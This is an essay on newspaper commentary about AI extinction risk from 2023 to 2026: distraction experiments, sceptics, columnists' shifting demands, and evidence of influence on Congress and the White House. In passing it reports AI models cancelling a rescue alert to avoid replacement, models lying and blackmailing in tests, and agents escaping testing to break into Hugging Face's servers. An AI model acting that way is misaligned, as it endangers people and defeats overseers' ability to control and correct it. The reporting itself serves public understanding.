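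The headlines about existential threats raised participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause such disasters by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June, on a five-point scale. Ratings of immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 in February and 0.12 in June, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people. The June rise in immediate-harm ratings was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. Participants still thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential disaster.

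In the May experiment, however, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after the same correction. The larger June experiment did not reproduce the effect. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably concluded that these mixed results gave no consistent evidence of distraction.

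The experiments can't show what happens to editors or legislators. A participant can rate two dangers highly, but an editor has one front page and a committee has limited time for hearings. Reading five headlines once is also very different from living through a month of coverage like September 2026. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the findings count against a simple version of the distraction hypothesis, but says they don't settle the effects on funding, regulatory attention and institutional agendas.

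Some climate campaigners believe they have already lost attention to AI. In an article by Chico Harlan that Asharq Al-Awsat published in Arabic, Leah Stokes, a professor of environmental policy, complains that AI is taking all the attention while heatwaves are already killing people. Harlan expected Trump and Xi to discuss AI safety at their September meeting, but probably not climate change. The experiments couldn't measure this kind of competition for attention. The meeting is a poor test case, however, because Trump calls climate change a hoax and was unlikely to raise it anyway.

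Calling extinction risk a distraction assumes that it matters less than the alternatives. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public weighs large risks, discusses an editorial in which the journal Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". This is sensible advice if the doomsday is very unlikely, but if the chance were one in ten, almost every other subject would matter less. A critic therefore has to argue about the probability first. Legislators may not have to choose which risks to address, since Vermeer thinks the development practices that reduce the risk of extinction would also reduce AI's smaller and more certain harms.

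### What David Brooks thinks machines lack

David Brooks, a New York Times columnist, sounded amazed by AI in the spring of 2023. On PBS he called it "100 times more important" than anything else under discussion. He had first thought it might matter as much as mobile phones, but now compared it to the Industrial Revolution. He foresaw great dangers, but only a "slight peril that it will take over the Earth", as quoted in Current's *Reflections on A.I. in the wake of David Brooks's comments last week* (2023). That year he also wrote *In the Age of A.I., Major in Being Human*.

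By 31 July 2024, Brooks was reassuring his friends in the humanities. In *Many People Fear A.I. They Shouldn't* (Brooks, 2024), he described himself as an optimist because he didn't expect AI to be as powerful as its evangelists did. He thought it would never replace people and would end up as "a useful tool", and that many fears of AI came from underestimating the human mind. He had never thought a takeover very likely, so the bigger change was in how powerful he expected AI to become.

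Brooks thinks an AI "mind" lacks consciousness, understanding, emotions, moral sentiments and agency, among other things. A machine could be dangerous without most of these, and a lack of moral sentiments would make it more dangerous, because pity and shame help stop people from doing terrible things to one another.

Agency is the most important item on the list. If a machine can't pursue an aim, a person has to direct it at every step and can stop at any time. Brooks may have meant a self that wants things and takes responsibility for its actions, and nobody has shown that an AI has one. But the extinction argument requires only that an AI keep pursuing a goal. In 2024 it was reasonable to doubt that AI could do this to any great extent, but the Hugging Face break-in made that doubt harder to sustain.

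*Critique of 'Many People Fear A.I. They Shouldn't' by David Brooks* argues that Brooks never names a testable ability that AI will always lack. Since evolution produced human intelligence, he would need to name a capability that evolution developed but science could never replicate. This argument shows that Brooks hasn't proved his case, but not that engineers will replicate human intelligence soon or with today's methods.

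Brooks expected bad people to do harm with AI but took comfort that "most people are pretty decent". That is true, and a good reason to expect more useful medical research than crime, but it is less reassuring about catastrophe, where the damage depends on the worst user. If a tool let anyone make a plague, one murderer could start one even if a million other users were decent.

### Testing, markets and slow change

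Some writers expect the ordinary course of business to keep AI safe. To Vima's *Don't let AI fears ruin Christmas*, a column syndicated from The Wall Street Journal, argues that AI will have to earn people's trust before anyone lets it launch nuclear weapons or engineer new forms of life. It will first make endless smaller decisions, such as which television programme someone might like or how a self-driving car should react to an odd situation. Manufacturers prove an electric switch millions of times where failure is tolerable before anyone installs it in a nuclear power plant, and AI will be proven the same way, according to the column.

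People make most machines safe this way, but a trained model, unlike a switch, may behave differently in a reactor than in a kitchen, because it responds to what it is told about its situation. In the experiment Friedman described, leading models cancelled a rescue alert after learning that the man in danger was about to replace them. A record of thousands of good television recommendations would not have predicted that. The argument also assumes that people will wait for the results, but the military used AI to help choose targets in Iran with too little time to check them, and OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's servers without anyone deciding that they had earned that access.

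David Wallace-Wells, who writes a newsletter for the Times, was sceptical about how fast AI would change the world. In *We're already living in the post-A.I. future* (August 2025), he recalled Katja Grace's 2023 survey, in which between a third and a half of top researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or something equally bad. Two years after the survey, he thought that AI might change the world but probably wouldn't "remake it".

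The economist Robert Shiller, who studies how popular stories affect markets, thought the alarm itself was harmful. In a guest essay for the Times, which the Salt Lake Tribune reprinted in June 2026, Shiller (2026) urged people to stop freaking out and reminded companies that they would find it much harder to sell anything during a recession. This is a useful warning about how to talk to the public, but the harm a story does to business is not evidence that the story is false.

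### One apocalypse after another

A New York Times essay from September 2026, which the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 published in translation, describes Coxon as the latest in a line of heralds of doom that perhaps began with the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg. It presents climate change, Covid and AI as the greatest of many existential fears, which also include falling birth rates, smartphones and the collapse of American democracy. The essay argues that these fears share a sense of suddenly losing control, which people feel more sharply because they expect to be in control.

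The essay then compares AI forecasts with what happened. It finds that they have been good, and sometimes too cautious, about coding and mathematics, where clear rules govern success. As late as 2024, forecasters did not expect AI to solve one of the million-dollar Millennium problems before 2035, but OpenAI has already claimed to have solved one, although mathematicians dispute the claim. Predictions about the wider economy have been much too aggressive. Amodei had warned that unemployment might reach 20 per cent within a few years, but it remains near record lows. The investor Leopold Aschenbrenner suggested that AI might bring growth of 30 per cent this decade, but the American economy is growing by less than 2 per cent. Outside the computer, even a very intelligent system has to deal with bureaucracy, politics and shortages of materials, and the essay suggests that this probably limits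 disasters as well as abundance.

This is the most useful of the sceptical arguments because it shows which forecasts deserve trust. It is most reassuring about disasters that would require factories or laboratories, such as those in the RAND study, and less so about cyberattacks. Breaking into computers is much more like coding than like running an economy, so by the essay's own rule people should expect AI to get good at it quickly. Destroying something is also usually easier than building it. Replacing a power station takes permits, suppliers and years of work, while an attacker may need only the password.

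The comparison with Covid offers limited reassurance, since infections stopped rising exponentially partly because governments restricted travel, billions of people stayed at home and scientists developed vaccines at record speed. When mass vaccination began that December, only about a third of Americans had caught the virus. The essay gives those measures much of the credit. Something similar may be happening with the climate. According to Harlan, scientists once thought the world might warm by 4°C, and now expect about 2.6°C under current policies. In both cases the worst outcome became less likely after frightened people acted, so neither is a good reason to ignore the next warning.

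Other writers found the succession of predicted apocalypses funny or tiresome. In Il Foglio's *No sooner have you prepared for one apocalypse than another one arrives* (2026), the columnist recalls spending the summer reading that everyone would die of heat. The weather cooled, and the columnist had just taken out a thin jumper when exiles from Silicon Valley announced that AI would kill everyone instead. The columnist opened Instagram for comfort and found a Times video about apocalyptic fascism. The columnist doubts that such warnings help anyone control the climate or AI, and blames them for frightening people who can't cope with the fear.

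Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) looks for the origin of popular fears that technology would end civilisation. These fears did not accompany the early Industrial Revolution. Benjamin Franklin watched the first hot-air balloons, realised that air power would change war, and hoped it might convince kings that war was foolish. Even after the 1860s, when trains and electric light were changing city life, the closest parallel was a worry among intellectuals that Britain and other industrial countries would run out of coal. If people have not always feared that new machines would end civilisation, something about modern societies may encourage the fear. But the essay grants that each prediction has its own reasoning, which readers should judge separately.

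That concession limits what the history can prove. Knowing why people enjoy stories about the end of the world may explain why Coxon's post spread so far, but can't show whether his former colleagues know how to control a superintelligence. The Hinternet's *On Doomerism* also treats doom as a general condition that attaches itself to one object after another, but makes an exception for war between nuclear powers. Its writer evidently thinks some apocalyptic fears are justified, so each one has to be judged on its evidence.

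### Who changed their minds in 2026

Many sceptics saw no need to reconsider after the Hugging Face break-in. In *Some of All Fears*, a newsletter essay published ten days after Coxon resigned, Andrew Sharp (2026) said the damage had been very limited and the reporting arguably much too dramatic. He didn't deny that AI would soon improve itself. He could imagine escaped agents roaming the internet and scamming people to pay for computing power, but he saw no sign that they would have malicious plans or that humans would be unable to respond.

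Sharp supported this with specific safeguards. Launching a nuclear missile requires several people, and most large banks keep backup records offline. These examples are a better response to particular scenarios than general remarks about human resilience. He also pointed out that in 2019 Amodei and his colleagues at OpenAI had considered GPT-2, which was weak by later standards, too dangerous to release. That record is a reason to discount Amodei's warning that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. But the warning has a deadline, so readers will be able to judge part of it by September 2027.

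Narayanan and his co-author reposted their essay on probabilities more than two years after writing it, saying that the new estimates were no more rigorous than the old ones. In November, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) still distinguished AI safety from AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* Hiltzik treated the break-in as further proof that the humans involved needed oversight.

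In *Will AI Kill Us All?*, a writer for The American Conservative moved in the other direction. He called himself "a little skeptical" after a lifetime of warnings, then added, "But that is changing." He had asked an AI system how AI might plausibly cause extinction, and found some of its answers more convincing than the idea of car emissions ending civilisation. He is open about how he came to be worried, but a chatbot trained on the literature on AI risk can repeat its scenarios fluently whether or not they are likely.

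Talking Points Memo's *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators* conceded less. After the columnist had criticised the panic, a friend told him that strange people might still be describing real risks. He agreed, but said that if the AI insiders weren't reliable narrators, he wasn't sure who was. The friend had sent him a newer RAND report, and he found its assumptions about existential risk hard to follow. He still thought its main recommendations were sensible: developers should establish that a new system is safe before building it or releasing it widely, and public institutions should take part in the decision.

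## Whether the columns influenced people in power

To get a government to act, a columnist needs officials to read him or talk to him, give the subject some of their limited attention, come to agree with him, and change a law or a budget as a result. A senator may read every column on AI and disagree with all of them, and a government may adopt a columnist's proposal for reasons it already had.

### Seven people in Congress

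In 2023 Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours asked Klein what people worried about AI should be doing. Klein said his friends in AI safety feared human extinction and loved talking to him about it, but hadn't heard of Alondra Nelson, who had run the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, or Ted Lieu, a congressman with his own AI proposals. He said they also hadn't read the speech in which Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, set out his plans for AI. As far as Klein could see, they weren't really trying to meet these people.

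In Klein's experience, about seven people matter on any issue in Congress, because the other members listen to them. Ideas often reach them through documents that hardly anyone else reads. Klein had seen proposals move from posts on LessWrong, an online forum popular with the AI safety community, into think-tank white papers. A report with seven readers can succeed if five of them are congressional aides working on the subject. He also understood that *Jump-Starting America*, a book by two economists that most people have never read, had been important to the CHIPS bill on semiconductor manufacturing.

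The man who gave this account wrote a newspaper column, but he doesn't mention columns in it. An idea can get from a forum to a white paper to a Senate aide without any columnist noticing. A column might still help by giving the aide a reason to look for the white paper, or by leading her boss to expect voters to ask about it soon.

Klein plainly had access. He told Wiblin he had "been around these conversations" in which people warned Schumer that explainability, a requirement that companies be able to show how a system reached its answer, might not be possible. Schumer kept it in his plans anyway. Klein wanted it too, but he didn't claim credit for it, and journalists who cover Congress are around many conversations without influencing them. When Klein interviewed Ben Buchanan two years later, the former official was helping to persuade him.

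Klein also warned his audience not to mistake attention for progress. Climate change and immigration have been prominent issues for years, and Congress has repeatedly failed to act on them. He said legislation often becomes harder to pass as the argument over it gets more heated, and that a committee working quietly might have a better chance. If he is right, a columnist who makes AI a national argument could make a law less likely.

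### "Achieve X before you can release"

In March 2023 Klein called for an enforceable decision to slow AI down. A few months later he advised other people not to put it that way. He told Wiblin that neither "We're going to slow you down" nor asking for a pause because the companies might kill everybody was a winning position. He preferred a law of the form "achieve X before you can release a product", where X might be a standard of reliability or explainability. Companies would have to slow down to meet it, much as builders of nuclear power stations do. He thought a strict enough rule on interpretability, the ability to understand what happens inside a model, could make the leading systems of 2023 unlawful, since their makers didn't know how to comply.

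Klein suggested liability as another way to achieve this. A microwave manufacturer isn't responsible if he hits someone with his microwave, but is responsible if it explodes when his four-year-old bangs on the buttons. A similar rule for AI would make developers pay for harms they could reasonably have predicted or tested for. They would then want a record of thorough testing to show a court, and would fear a lawsuit that uncovered staff emails saying the model wasn't ready.

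Klein was less sure about outside audits. He had spoken to some auditors and was far from convinced they understood the models well enough. He worried about "audit-washing", in which a certificate reassures the public without establishing much. He thought audits could work if AI improved at a moderate pace, but if it improved exponentially, he said, policy would fall behind.

The political advice is shrewd because voters who find the idea of extinction ridiculous can still agree that a product should work before a company sells it. But a standard that nobody can meet is a ban. The companies would say so, and politicians who thought they were voting for quality would then have to defend a ban. The rule also applies only at release, which was Klein's objection when Jensen Huang proposed much the same thing to him in 2026.

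### What the vice president had read

In May 2025 Vice President J. D. Vance told Douthat in an interview that he had read a paper by Kokotajlo, almost certainly *AI 2027*, one of the AI safety community's best-known works. Douthat had published his interview with Kokotajlo less than a week before the Vance interview appeared. According to a machine-made transcript, Metacast's *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, Vance said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," and added that he hadn't listened to the podcast.

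This is good evidence that the forecast reached the White House, but it doesn't show that a columnist was responsible. Vance had read the forecast itself. Douthat got him to say so in public and then asked what he would do about it.

Vance's answers suggest that reading the forecast had not persuaded him. On jobs, he expected AI to help truck drivers work more efficient hours and get more sleep. Douthat said this assumed a relatively slow pace of change, and Vance agreed, although the forecast assumes a very fast one. Vance was much more worried about chatbots that keep lonely teenagers talking, and about a world in which no bank account is secure and AI disrupts communications in space.

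Douthat then asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He wondered whether China would keep going if the United States paused, in which case Americans might end up enslaved to Chinese-run AI.

Supporters of a pause could find this encouraging. Officials in Washington usually answer questions about new technology by saying that America must beat China, and in February 2025 Vance had told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Three months later he was at least treating a pause as something a government might consider. Mowshowitz took this as an opening bid to stop if it were necessary and China stopped too.

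Alternatively, the forecast may have hardened Vance's position. He repeated the fear of falling behind China that drives the government in *AI 2027*, but did not mention where that fear leads in the scenario. The contrast with his Paris speech is not very strong evidence that he changed his mind, since politicians speak differently to foreign governments than on a fellow Catholic's podcast.

The Church may have influenced Vance more than any newspaper did. He told Douthat, at the American embassy in Rome, that he had talked to Pope Leo that day about his worries over technology and young people. He said that the American government was not equipped to provide full moral leadership on AI, but that the Church was. When the Pope's encyclical came out a year later, Vance told NBC News that he had read only "bits and pieces" but that what he had read sounded "very profound" (OSV News, 2026).

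At the start of September 2026, Vance went further. When the Christian podcaster Bryce Crawford asked him about the end times, he described "some really, really weird spiritual dark energy" around some uses of AI. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) contrasts his tone with that of the Trump administration, which was promoting deregulation and data centres. By then Vance had voiced unease about AI in public for more than a year, but it had not become government policy. Nothing in the remark suggests that he was thinking of Kokotajlo's forecast that AI would automate AI research.

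### An experiment with real op-eds

A single politician's remarks can't show whether opinion writing changes minds, because nobody knows what he would have thought without it. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) dealt with that problem by randomly assigning participants to read either one of five published libertarian op-eds or nothing. One op-ed questioned new spending on Amtrak, the passenger railway. The others complained that politicians were bullying climate sceptics, proposed a flat income tax, proposed replacing the government's health service for veterans with vouchers, and defended Wall Street. Each piece was laid out as the newspaper had printed it. Everyone then answered the same questions on all five subjects.

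The researchers did this with two samples. The first came from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, and they resurveyed it after 10 and 30 days. The second consisted of what they called elites, including journalists, congressional aides, law professors and bankers, whom they resurveyed once, after 10 days. A later *Errata* note puts the samples at 3,571 and 2,181 and corrects ten errors in the paper, none of which affects its conclusions.

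On average, an op-ed moved views on its subject by 0.52 standard deviations among the public and 0.28 among elites. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.) Coppock and colleagues also express the effect as a shift of 10 to 20 percentage points, for example from 50 per cent agreement with the writer among people who read nothing to 60 to 70 per cent among those who read the piece. Views on the other subjects hardly moved, so the op-eds weren't just making people more libertarian generally. Both Democrats and Republicans moved towards the writer's view, although Republicans moved further in the public sample.

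About half of the effect had disappeared after 10 days. The researchers expected it to keep shrinking, but among the public it changed little between day 10 and day 30. They have no 30-day result for the elites. According to the World Economic Forum (2018), Alexander Coppock and his colleagues estimated that an op-ed costs between 50 cents and $3 for each person whose mind it changes. That would make it a bargain, even at the $5,000 to $25,000 that the paper gives as the usual price of having a professional write and place one.

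Two of the three researchers worked for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Cato paid the participants, and its scholars had written four of the op-eds. It publishes hundreds of op-eds a year, so it had an interest in evidence that they work. However, Cato had agreed to publication whatever the results, and the researchers had registered most of their analysis in advance, which limits how much they could have adjusted it to get a particular result.

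The results are harder to apply to Klein or Noonan because the participants read what they were given, whereas a newspaper reader can skip a column about AI, and the readers least worried about AI may be the most likely to skip it. Coppock and colleagues describe an earlier study that sent some Virginia households The Washington Post, some The Washington Times and others neither. It found little effect on people's opinions of political events, though both papers increased support for the Democratic candidate for governor. Many of those households may not have read the papers, which is a weakness in the study, though people also leave newspapers unread in ordinary life.

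Most people have never thought about how to fund Amtrak, so one article may be most of what they know about it. They already have ideas about AI from *The Terminator* and, by the autumn of 2026, from a month of contradictory headlines. A Times reader might see an alarmed column by Klein one day and a reassuring one by Brooks another, and the experiment didn't test what happens when good writers disagree.

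Of the five subjects, climate change is the closest to AI because scientists are also warning of a danger that has mostly yet to arrive. The climate op-ed had the smallest effect on the public, roughly half the average. It argued for less alarm, so its result may not be good evidence of how well a writer can increase alarm. The researchers left it out of the elite study because they expected too few participants to fill another group, so there is no result for officials on climate change.

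The elites who completed the survey were also fewer than 7 per cent of the people on the researchers' list of 32,498 email addresses. People who answer a stranger's questionnaire may be more open to argument than those who don't. The group's average response is also a poor guide to the seven members of Congress who, on Klein's account, would decide the matter. The experiment makes it plausible that a column could persuade an official, but it doesn't show whether any column on AI did.

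A legislator quoting a column in a hearing would be somewhat better evidence of influence, though it would mainly show that the legislator had noticed the column. The paper cites a claim that lawmakers routinely share op-eds during debates to win over their colleagues. A lawmaker who does this presumably already agrees with the op-ed and wants a respectable name on her side, so if it persuades anyone, it is the colleagues she sends it to.

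### Events or columns

The Hugging Face break-in, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown are enough to explain the alarm of September 2026 without the columnists. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*, the podcast host Sebastian Mallaby says that the thrill and terror of AI had gone into overdrive "just in the past month". The first thing he mentions is that OpenAI's models had escaped from their testing environment.

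The timing favours this explanation. Klein, Roose and Noonan had been writing about the danger since 2023, and Douthat's interview with Kokotajlo appeared in 2025, yet by early 2026 people were remarking that the subject had vanished. Friedman's plea to slow down appeared two weeks after Coxon resigned, so it can't have started the alarm. Bernie Sanders cited Coxon's post when he tried to get fellow senators to a briefing.

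Klein told Wiblin in 2023 that attention had already drifted and would return when a powerful system went wrong in some banal way, such as a huge scam or a failure of critical infrastructure. He also said that policymakers relied to a worrying degree on the people building AI, and named Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis as the sort of people Joe Biden talked to. If officials mostly listen to the companies, a warning from Dario Amodei should influence them more than many columns repeating what his employees say in private.

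But events don't explain everything, because people have to interpret them. A reader who had never heard of misalignment might have taken the break-in for an ordinary hack, while someone who had read *This Changes Everything* already had an explanation for why a company might lose control of its own product.

### The preference cascade

In the week of Coxon's resignation, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that a "preference cascade" had already been under way, with people finally admitting they thought AI might kill everyone. In a preference cascade, people keep a view to themselves until they have heard enough others express it. Mowshowitz said that Coxon had turned the cascade into an avalanche.

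Suppose ten senators are secretly afraid of AI and none of them wants to sound mad. The first will speak regardless, the second once one colleague has spoken, the third once two have, and so on, so all ten soon speak. Now suppose the second senator is slightly more timid and waits for two colleagues instead of one. The first speaks, nobody follows, and an observer concludes that the Senate isn't worried, although the senators' opinions of AI haven't changed.

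A columnist could matter a great deal in such a situation by making one or two people a little braver. Fear of AI sounds less irrational after appearing in The New York Times for three years. A Republican reluctant to quote a Berkeley activist could quote Noonan, a former Reagan speechwriter. But such a small influence would leave almost no trace, and the person influenced might not remember it. So although the cascade theory makes it more plausible that the columns had a large effect, it also makes that effect harder to prove.

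Mowshowitz does not measure the cascade. He has been warning about AI for years, and it would be natural for him to think that others had secretly agreed with him all along. Roose reported that people kept giving him higher estimates of the chance of catastrophe in private than in public, which fits Mowshowitz's account. But Roose's examples came mostly from the world of AI, and politicians may have had no hidden estimate to reveal. They may simply have become frightened in September because everyone around them seemed to be.

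In Mowshowitz's account, politicians already held the beliefs they began to voice in September, and three years of columns could plausibly have helped form them. If politicians instead took their fear from one another that month, the older columns matter less. Confidential surveys of the same officials before and after Coxon's post could distinguish between these explanations, and years from now their private messages might too.

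### From alarm to law

None of this evidence links a column to a change in the law. Mowshowitz was struck that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence outright that same week, and he no longer thought it so crazy to imagine such a bill passing. The ban went further than what Klein had considered winnable in 2023. But any member of Congress can introduce a bill, and this one's sponsors were already suspicious of large technology companies.

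Klein had guessed that the size of the response would depend on the size of the disaster. If AI cut off Houston's electricity for three days, he told Wiblin, Congress might pass rules on testing AI before using it in critical infrastructure, but it wouldn't nationalise the industry. If a million people died, almost anything might become possible. If AI killed people a couple at a time, he suggested American gun laws as a guide to the likely response. The Hugging Face break-in killed nobody, and the companies' main concession at the White House that month was a set of voluntary controls. That is about the response Klein's guess would lead us to expect, whether or not the columns had been written.

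Britain's example suggests that governments can act on AI risk without much pressure from columnists. It held the Bletchley summit and set up its testing institute although its columnists wrote about extinction less often than Klein or Friedman. Wiblin, who lived in London, had noticed by that summer that the risk was more prominent in policy discussions there than in Washington. Klein thought Britain was freer to worry about the harms because it didn't expect to dominate the technology.

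Ian Hogarth, the investor whose essay on "God-like AI" Noonan had quoted in April 2023, became head of the British government's AI taskforce that June, and the taskforce grew into the AI Safety Institute. The essay may have helped him get the post, or ministers may already have known him as someone who understood the industry. Either way, he wrote as an outsider and acted on his warning by taking a government job, which a columnist could do only by giving up the column.

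## From extinction warnings to preparing for AGI

Dated columns by nine writers only partly support the three-period history that people often give of this commentary. In that history, columnists feared extinction in 2023, had moved on to jobs, government readiness and competition with China by 2025, and returned to extinction in September 2026. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy gave the first half of this history in March 2026, when it introduced a discussion with Nate Soares. It recalled the open letter, the draft bills and the famous scientists touring the world with warnings, then wrote, "we moved on".

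| Columnist | 2023 | 2024 to mid-2026 | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klein | March. Fear: people can't control what they are building. Demand: an enforceable decision to slow down | March 2025. Fear: AGI arrives before the government is ready. Demand: prepare | October. Fear: a gradual loss of control and understanding. Demand: none, though in September he would not trust the companies to police themselves |
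| Roose | February. Fear: chatbots that manipulate people. Demand: keep Bing's chatbot away from the public | March 2025. Fear: AGI catches institutions unprepared. Demand: start preparing now | September. Fear: AI escapes human control. Demand: a coordinated pause and regulation |
| Friedman | March. Fear: companies build AI without anything like nuclear controls. Demand: broad coalitions to govern it | September 2025. Fear: criminals, rogue machines and mutual distrust. Demand: joint American and Chinese rules | September. Fear: AI that nobody can control. Demand: slow down until people can |
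| Douthat | — | May 2025. Fear: superintelligence kills people or makes them obsolete. Demand: pay attention | Left The New York Times in July |
| Noonan | March. Fear: uncontrollable AI from reckless makers. Demand: stop for a few years | August 2025. Fear: lost jobs. Demand: retraining and income support | September, in a Mint column that is probably hers. Fear: an "existential" danger. Demand: sell only what is guaranteed safe |
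| Brooks | Spring. Fear: great dangers, but only a "slight peril" of a takeover. Demand: cultivate human skills | July 2024. Fear: bad people using AI. Demand: stop being afraid | — |
| Gray | August. Fear: machines that rewrite themselves. Demand: none | April 2026. Fear: AI is already passing out of control. Demand: none | — |
| Hague | June. Fear: the British state is unprepared. Demand: prepare it | January 2025. Fear: Britain falls behind. Demand: adopt AI faster | — |
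| Malik | June. Fear: people blame machines for their own decisions. Demand: hold people responsible | March 2024. Fear: companies use alarm to evade scrutiny. Demand: scrutinise them | — |

Most of these columns mention several fears, so picking the main one involves some judgement.

### Who fits the pattern

Noonan best fits the shift from extinction warnings to preparing for AGI. In *AI Is Here, and a Quiet Havoc Has Begun*, written in the summer of 2025, she called the remaking of American employment the biggest domestic political story of the time. She quoted the newsletter writer John Ellis, who expected firms in his Connecticut county to employ 10 to 25 per cent fewer insurance brokers, lawyers and accountants within about two or three years. She asked ChatGPT what politicians should do and thought its answers, retraining and temporary income support, were sound. She also predicted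 a great political battle over who would share the AI companies' profits. She cited *AI 2027* only to show how quickly AI was arriving, and didn't mention that in one of its endings the machines kill everyone.

Noonan had already returned to her worry about control in February 2026, in *Brace Yourself for the AI Tsunami*. She compared the public to people on a beach who see a huge wave and don't know which way to run. She wrote about lost jobs, but also about models that had lied and resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's tests, and wondered whether AI's creators still controlled it. She made no demands, perhaps because she felt what she called "a resigned terror".

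Klein fits only the middle of the three periods well. Within weeks of citing the 10 per cent survey in 2023, he was telling listeners that the companies' incentives worried him more than rogue machines did. He interviewed Yudkowsky about extinction in October 2025, when columnists had supposedly dropped the subject. In October 2026, when they had supposedly returned to it, his guest on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026) was Arvind Narayanan, who considers AI a normal technology. *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* (2026), published by Talking Points Memo the same month, describes Klein's interview with David Robinson, who had resigned from OpenAI and wanted AI regulated like nuclear power or aviation.

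Several other columnists did not follow this shift from extinction warnings to preparing for AGI. Douthat discussed extinction most fully in May 2025, in the middle of the lull. Gray feared a loss of control in both periods. Hague started with government readiness, two years before it became a common theme. Brooks and Malik never thought extinction likely enough to warn about.

The columnists' demands follow the pattern more closely than their fears do. Klein and Noonan asked for a slowdown in 2023. Nobody in the middle column did, and Friedman said in September 2025 that neither Washington nor Beijing would want limits that held back its AI industry. His April 2026 proposal to restrict the release of models like Claude Mythos Preview came closest. In September 2026, Friedman and Roose both wanted AI development to slow down. They had asked for other things in 2023, so the renewed demand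 for a slowdown came mainly from different people.

Other columnists turned to AI from their usual subjects in early 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI's authoritarianism a bigger threat than Trump's?*, apparently by Will Bunch, begins with a Cleveland newspaper editor who has an AI tool write stories from his reporters' notes. It then covers job losses, data centres and schools, and argues that society should regulate or ban the harmful uses. It gives one sentence to the possibility that robots take over the world. Maureen Dowd worried that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, was too immature to direct such a technology (QOSHE's *Real Despots Hijack Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

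Columnists also disagreed in September. The Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, wanted more alarm than Amodei had expressed. *Will the AI frenzy add up to anything?*, in the Hindustan Times, called it an "illusion" that anything specific and urgent could reduce the long-term risk. DT Next's *Why Are We at the Mercy of the World's Weirdest Men?* (2026) takes extinction seriously but is mostly about ownership. Its writer, who grew up afraid of nuclear war, asks readers to imagine the early Cold War if the heads of Boeing and Lockheed had owned the bombs. Noonan made much the same complaint in 2023.

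### Counting themes in newspapers

A handful of columnists may not be representative of their papers. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) examined a much larger sample of news from six regions and found that only a small share of articles covered existential risks. In North America, 50.9 per cent of articles covered societal risks, 32.9 per cent covered legal risks and risks to people's rights, and 6.7 per cent covered existential risks. The shares for all the categories add up to more than 100 per cent, so an article could count more than once. In European papers, the share for existential risks was 9 per cent, among the highest of any region.

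Warnings made up a much larger share of AI coverage after ChatGPT's release, and writers more often mentioned "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without explaining what they were. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compared sentences about AI from before and after the release, using FrameNet, a catalogue of typical situations and the words that evoke them. "Risk" and "harm", for example, evoke a situation in which something may be hurt. The researchers read random samples for each situation, then picked out the situations that involve danger.

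Writers used to be more precise about AI's risks. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) summarises a study of five American newspapers from 2009 to 2018, which discussed AI's benefits more often than its risks but described the risks more specifically. Vague fears are easier to redirect, because readers who have learned only that AI is dangerous may not notice when the subject changes from jobs one year to extinction the next. Some worry about control also predates ChatGPT. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) cites a study of 30 years of New York Times coverage that found growing concern about losing control of AI and growing hope for its use in healthcare.

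*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) sorted 74 Swedish articles by subject. Nine were mainly about risk, such as a warning that ChatGPT is a small step from AGI and therefore an existential threat. Thirteen were about the labour market, education or how the country should organise its AI development. The study wasn't looking for preparedness as such, but articles on practical questions like these already outnumbered warnings in Sweden soon after ChatGPT's release. American papers may have been different, since *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that coverage of every category of risk except privacy and security varied significantly from country to country.

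These studies all appeared before September 2026, so they can't test whether extinction returned as a theme that month. A count that tested this would have to record the danger each column described separately from the action it called for, because the two did not change together.

### Why the calls to slow down disappeared

The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy suggested that people got used to AI as they began using it for work, school and their children's birthday parties. In *Apocalypse Now?*, the media critic Kurtz (2025) quotes Roose on asking AI how to set his toaster oven for a turkey melt. An opinion piece on ArcaMax noted that six six-month periods had passed since the open letter demanded a six-month pause, and concluded, "Nothing fundamentally broke." The letter hadn't predicted a disaster within three years, but three years without one make its urgent request look foolish.

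Familiarity probably explains the public's mood better than it explains the columnists'. If using AI calmed people down, Roose and Klein should have become less worried as they came to rely on it, but they became more worried. AI was also more familiar than ever in September 2026. Kurtz was writing about a burst of alarm the previous October, which he contrasted with a year of cheerful articles about chatbots. His two examples were Stephen Witt's essay in The New York Times and a piece in The Washington Post by Eric Oliver, a professor at the University of Chicago. Kurtz calls Witt a columnist, but both men were outside contributors. Opinion editors were evidently still willing to publish articles about extinction, so the regular columnists could have written them too.

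Politics better explains the change in 2025. Donald Trump had cancelled Joe Biden's order on AI safety, and J. D. Vance had told the Paris summit that worrying about safety would not win the future, so a columnist who wanted Washington to listen had good reason to talk about readiness instead of safety. John Herrman describes a similar change in Dario Amodei in *The New Politics of the AI Apocalypse* (QOSHE, 2026). Amodei published a hopeful essay in 2024, partly because people took him for a "doomer", and then spent much of his time in public talking about China, lost jobs and being prepared. Herrman thinks American politics had forced an old argument among researchers into a left-right contest that fits it poorly.

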